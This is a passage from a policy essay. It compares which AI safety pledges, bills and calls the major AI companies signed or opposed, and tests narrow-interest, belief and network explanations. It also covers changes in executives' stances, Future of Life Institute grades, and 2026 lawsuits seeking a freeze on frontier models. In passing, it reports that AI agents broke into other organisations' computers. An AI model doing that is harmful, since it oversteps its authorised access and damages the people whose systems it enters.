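"Unclear" in the table means that the company took no clear public position of its own.

| Text | Cost to a signer | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Very low | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
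| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | Low | Founder | Founder | Founder | Founder | Joined May 2024 |
| AI Elections Accord, February 2024 | Very low | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Low, as companies set their own limits | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| SB 1047, 2024 | High | Opposed | Backed after amendments | Opposed | Unclear | Opposed |
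| SB 53, 2025 | Moderate | Asked for other routes | Endorsed | Unclear | Unclear | Praised once law |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Moderate | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused |
| Call to prohibit superintelligence, October 2025 | Very high | Staff only | Staff only | Staff only | Not in the institute's count | Nobody |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Low to moderate | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not among the named signers | Signed |
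| Paris Call, November 2026 | Low | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |

Texts that everyone signed don't help decide between the explanations, so the next table covers texts that divided the companies or that nearly all their leaders avoided. The predictions were made in hindsight, so a correct one is weaker evidence for an explanation than a wrong one is against it. "Narrow interest" is the theory that closed frontier companies want barriers against smaller and open-weight rivals.

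| Text | Narrow interest predicts | Belief predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in favour, Meta against | The same | Only Anthropic was in favour |
| EU code of practice | Open-weight companies refuse | Meta refuses | Meta refused, but Mistral signed |
| Call to prohibit superintelligence | Leaders of closed companies refuse | At least some worried leaders sign | They all refused, and the head of open-weight Z.ai signed |
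| Paris Call | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sign, open-weight companies refuse | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sign, Meta and Cohere refuse | Google stayed out, Cohere and Hugging Face signed |

A simpler version of commercial interest, in which companies avoid whatever is expensive, fits nearly every row, while the narrow theory fits badly. Anthropic is the main exception. It cautiously supported SB 1047 when OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it, and the obvious reason is Amodei's long record of worry about AI. But Anthropic gave that support only after asking for a weaker bill and getting one, and its leaders, like those of the other companies, did not sign the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban.

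Meta is also less of an outsider than it looked in 2023. Except for the Paris Call, it signed every text that carried no penalties, including some on severe risks. It has mainly resisted European supervision and Californian liability.

### How the leaders' tone changed

Altman's public statements became less alarming as OpenAI grew, and his position on regulation also changed. In 2023 he asked the Senate to create a licensing agency. In May 2025, when Senator Ted Cruz asked him how harmful a European-style system of prior approval would be, Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous."

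Altman later moved back toward supporting outside oversight. France took the unusual step of inviting AI executives to the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, according to Brookings. Altman said there that countries needed an "international forum" to draw up guardrails for AI, and that safety should not be left to technology companies (Newsday, 2026). A forum would be a much weaker measure than licensing, and it would leave someone else to write the rules.

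Amodei's estimates of the risk from AI have hardly changed. In July 2023 he put the risk that AI "will go wrong" at "maybe 10% or 20%", according to Fortune (2023). He gave 10 to 25% that October and about 25% in 2025. The wording differed each time, so the small differences between these figures mean nothing. His position on slowing down AI changed much more. He strongly opposed it in 2024, but by September 2026 he was among the most outspoken voices calling for a slowdown, according to Rugaber and colleagues.

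If an executive's estimate of the danger stays near one in five while his advice reverses, something else changed his advice. AI models had become far more capable, and AI agents had begun to break into other organisations' computers, so the danger was closer even if it was no more likely. Commercial motives are also possible. A slowdown that bound everyone would protect whichever company was ahead, and Anthropic was near the front. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and few investors like to hear that a company's main business should slow down.

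In 2023 Zuckerberg promised to think harder about the danger as superintelligence came closer. In July 2025 he wrote in a short essay, *Personal Superintelligence*, that it was now in sight. He kept his promise, at least in words, by writing that he expected "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. He described superintelligence mainly as a personal assistant for everyone, much as he had in 2023.

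LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start his own company, and he still had doubts about language models. By then he no longer set the direction of Meta's AI work. In June 2025 Meta had invested about $14 billion in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new superintelligence laboratory.

Three months before that, Wang had published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that any country that seeks sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, much as nuclear powers deter one another. It also calls for keeping the most dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists. Meta's new AI chief had therefore written a paper with the organiser of the extinction statement, which the company's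 chief scientist had mocked.

This is the closest thing to an experiment on the network explanation, and the result is mixed. Meta refused the European code a few weeks after Wang arrived, too soon to count as evidence. In the autumn of 2025, nobody from Meta had yet signed the Future of Life Institute's call. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes a request for Washington's help with a plan to slow AI down. By July 2026 its backers included Meta staff, among them Shengjia Zhao, the laboratory's chief scientist, who had come from OpenAI. Four months later Meta stayed out of the Paris Call. The new hires seem to have changed what Meta's researchers would sign, but not what the company would.

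### The Future of Life Institute's ratings

The institute also grades AI companies, using a panel of outside experts and several dozen indicators. Its first AI Safety Index, in December 2024, gave Anthropic a C, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+, xAI a D- and Meta an F. A year later Anthropic and OpenAI had a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D.

The three laboratories whose chief executives signed the extinction statement score highest both times, so signing went with somewhat better conduct. But an executive's worry about AI does not by itself make a company careful. Musk has warned about AI for longer and more loudly than almost anyone, and his company, xAI, scores about as badly as Meta.

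The grades also depend partly on signing, because one indicator in the December 2025 edition was the institute's count of who had endorsed its call to ban superintelligence. Companies could therefore lose credit for not signing the grader's own text. A C+ is also high only relative to other companies' grades. In the July 2025 edition, no company got more than a D for its plans to prevent existential harm, including those whose leaders had called for making that a global priority.

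### Old warnings in a new lawsuit

On 12 November 2026 four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The order they seek would forbid the companies to develop or deploy anything more capable than their best systems on the day of filing, according to Hetzscholdt's analysis of the 63-page complaint, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (2026). The plaintiffs rely on a Californian law against unfair business practices. No court had ruled by 13 November.

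Much of their case rests on AI agents that had already broken into other people's systems. The rest rests on what the companies' leaders have said. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), paragraphs 7 to 11 quote a warning for each company in turn:

- **OpenAI.** The plaintiffs quote Altman's blog post of 2015 and his joke from the same year about the end of the world, which they write that he "announced".
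- **Anthropic.** They cite Amodei's 25%, and a share prospectus two days old in which the company warned that a catastrophe could cause more harm than insurers could cover.
- **SpaceX.** They use Musk's line about summoning the demon.
- **Google.** They quote no executive, only a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".
- **Meta.** They quote Zuckerberg on making sure that superintelligence "serves rather than endangers us".

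The 2023 statement is not among these warnings. Its 22 words give no probability, name no company and admit no fault, so it would have been poor material for a lawyer, who could get more from a chief executive's own estimate of the risk as a percentage. The signatures could still help the plaintiffs argue that the companies knew of the danger, because each signer agreed in writing that reducing the risk should be a global priority.

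That makes a past signature potentially expensive in a way it was not in 2023. In an example with invented numbers, a signer in 2023 might have foreseen a 1% chance of such a lawsuit, costing $20 million to fight, and thought the signature would add a tenth to the bill. The expected cost of signing was then $20,000, which is negligible for OpenAI. Someone asked to sign today might put the chance at 50%, which raises the expected cost to $1 million. If the signature also made a freeze on new models slightly more likely, the cost could be many times higher.

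The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI names Altman personally as a defendant. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), which cites Reuters, the state asked the judge in September to bar new models without outside oversight, and an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models.

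The new legal cost of signing should make future signatures more informative. A lawsuit costs sincere and insincere signers the same money, but someone who fears extinction also gains something from the warning being heard, so executives who sign only for good publicity should drop out first. The cost can't make the 2023 signatures more informative, because hardly anyone foresaw it when deciding whether to sign.

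None of Meta's leaders signed the statement in 2023, but that did not protect the company from being sued in 2026. Microsoft is not a defendant, although Kevin Scott and Eric Horvitz signed. The plaintiffs evidently picked the companies they thought were building the most advanced models and then looked for quotations, and they found some even for Zuckerberg.

Executives can now be sued for agreeing with rivals to build AI more slowly, as well as for warning about AI while continuing to build it. In September 2026, another lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate a slowdown, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* (2026).

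A company that sells shares can't be completely silent, though cautious lawyers will recommend silence. Anthropic had to describe its risks to investors in its prospectus, and the plaintiffs were quoting the prospectus two days later.
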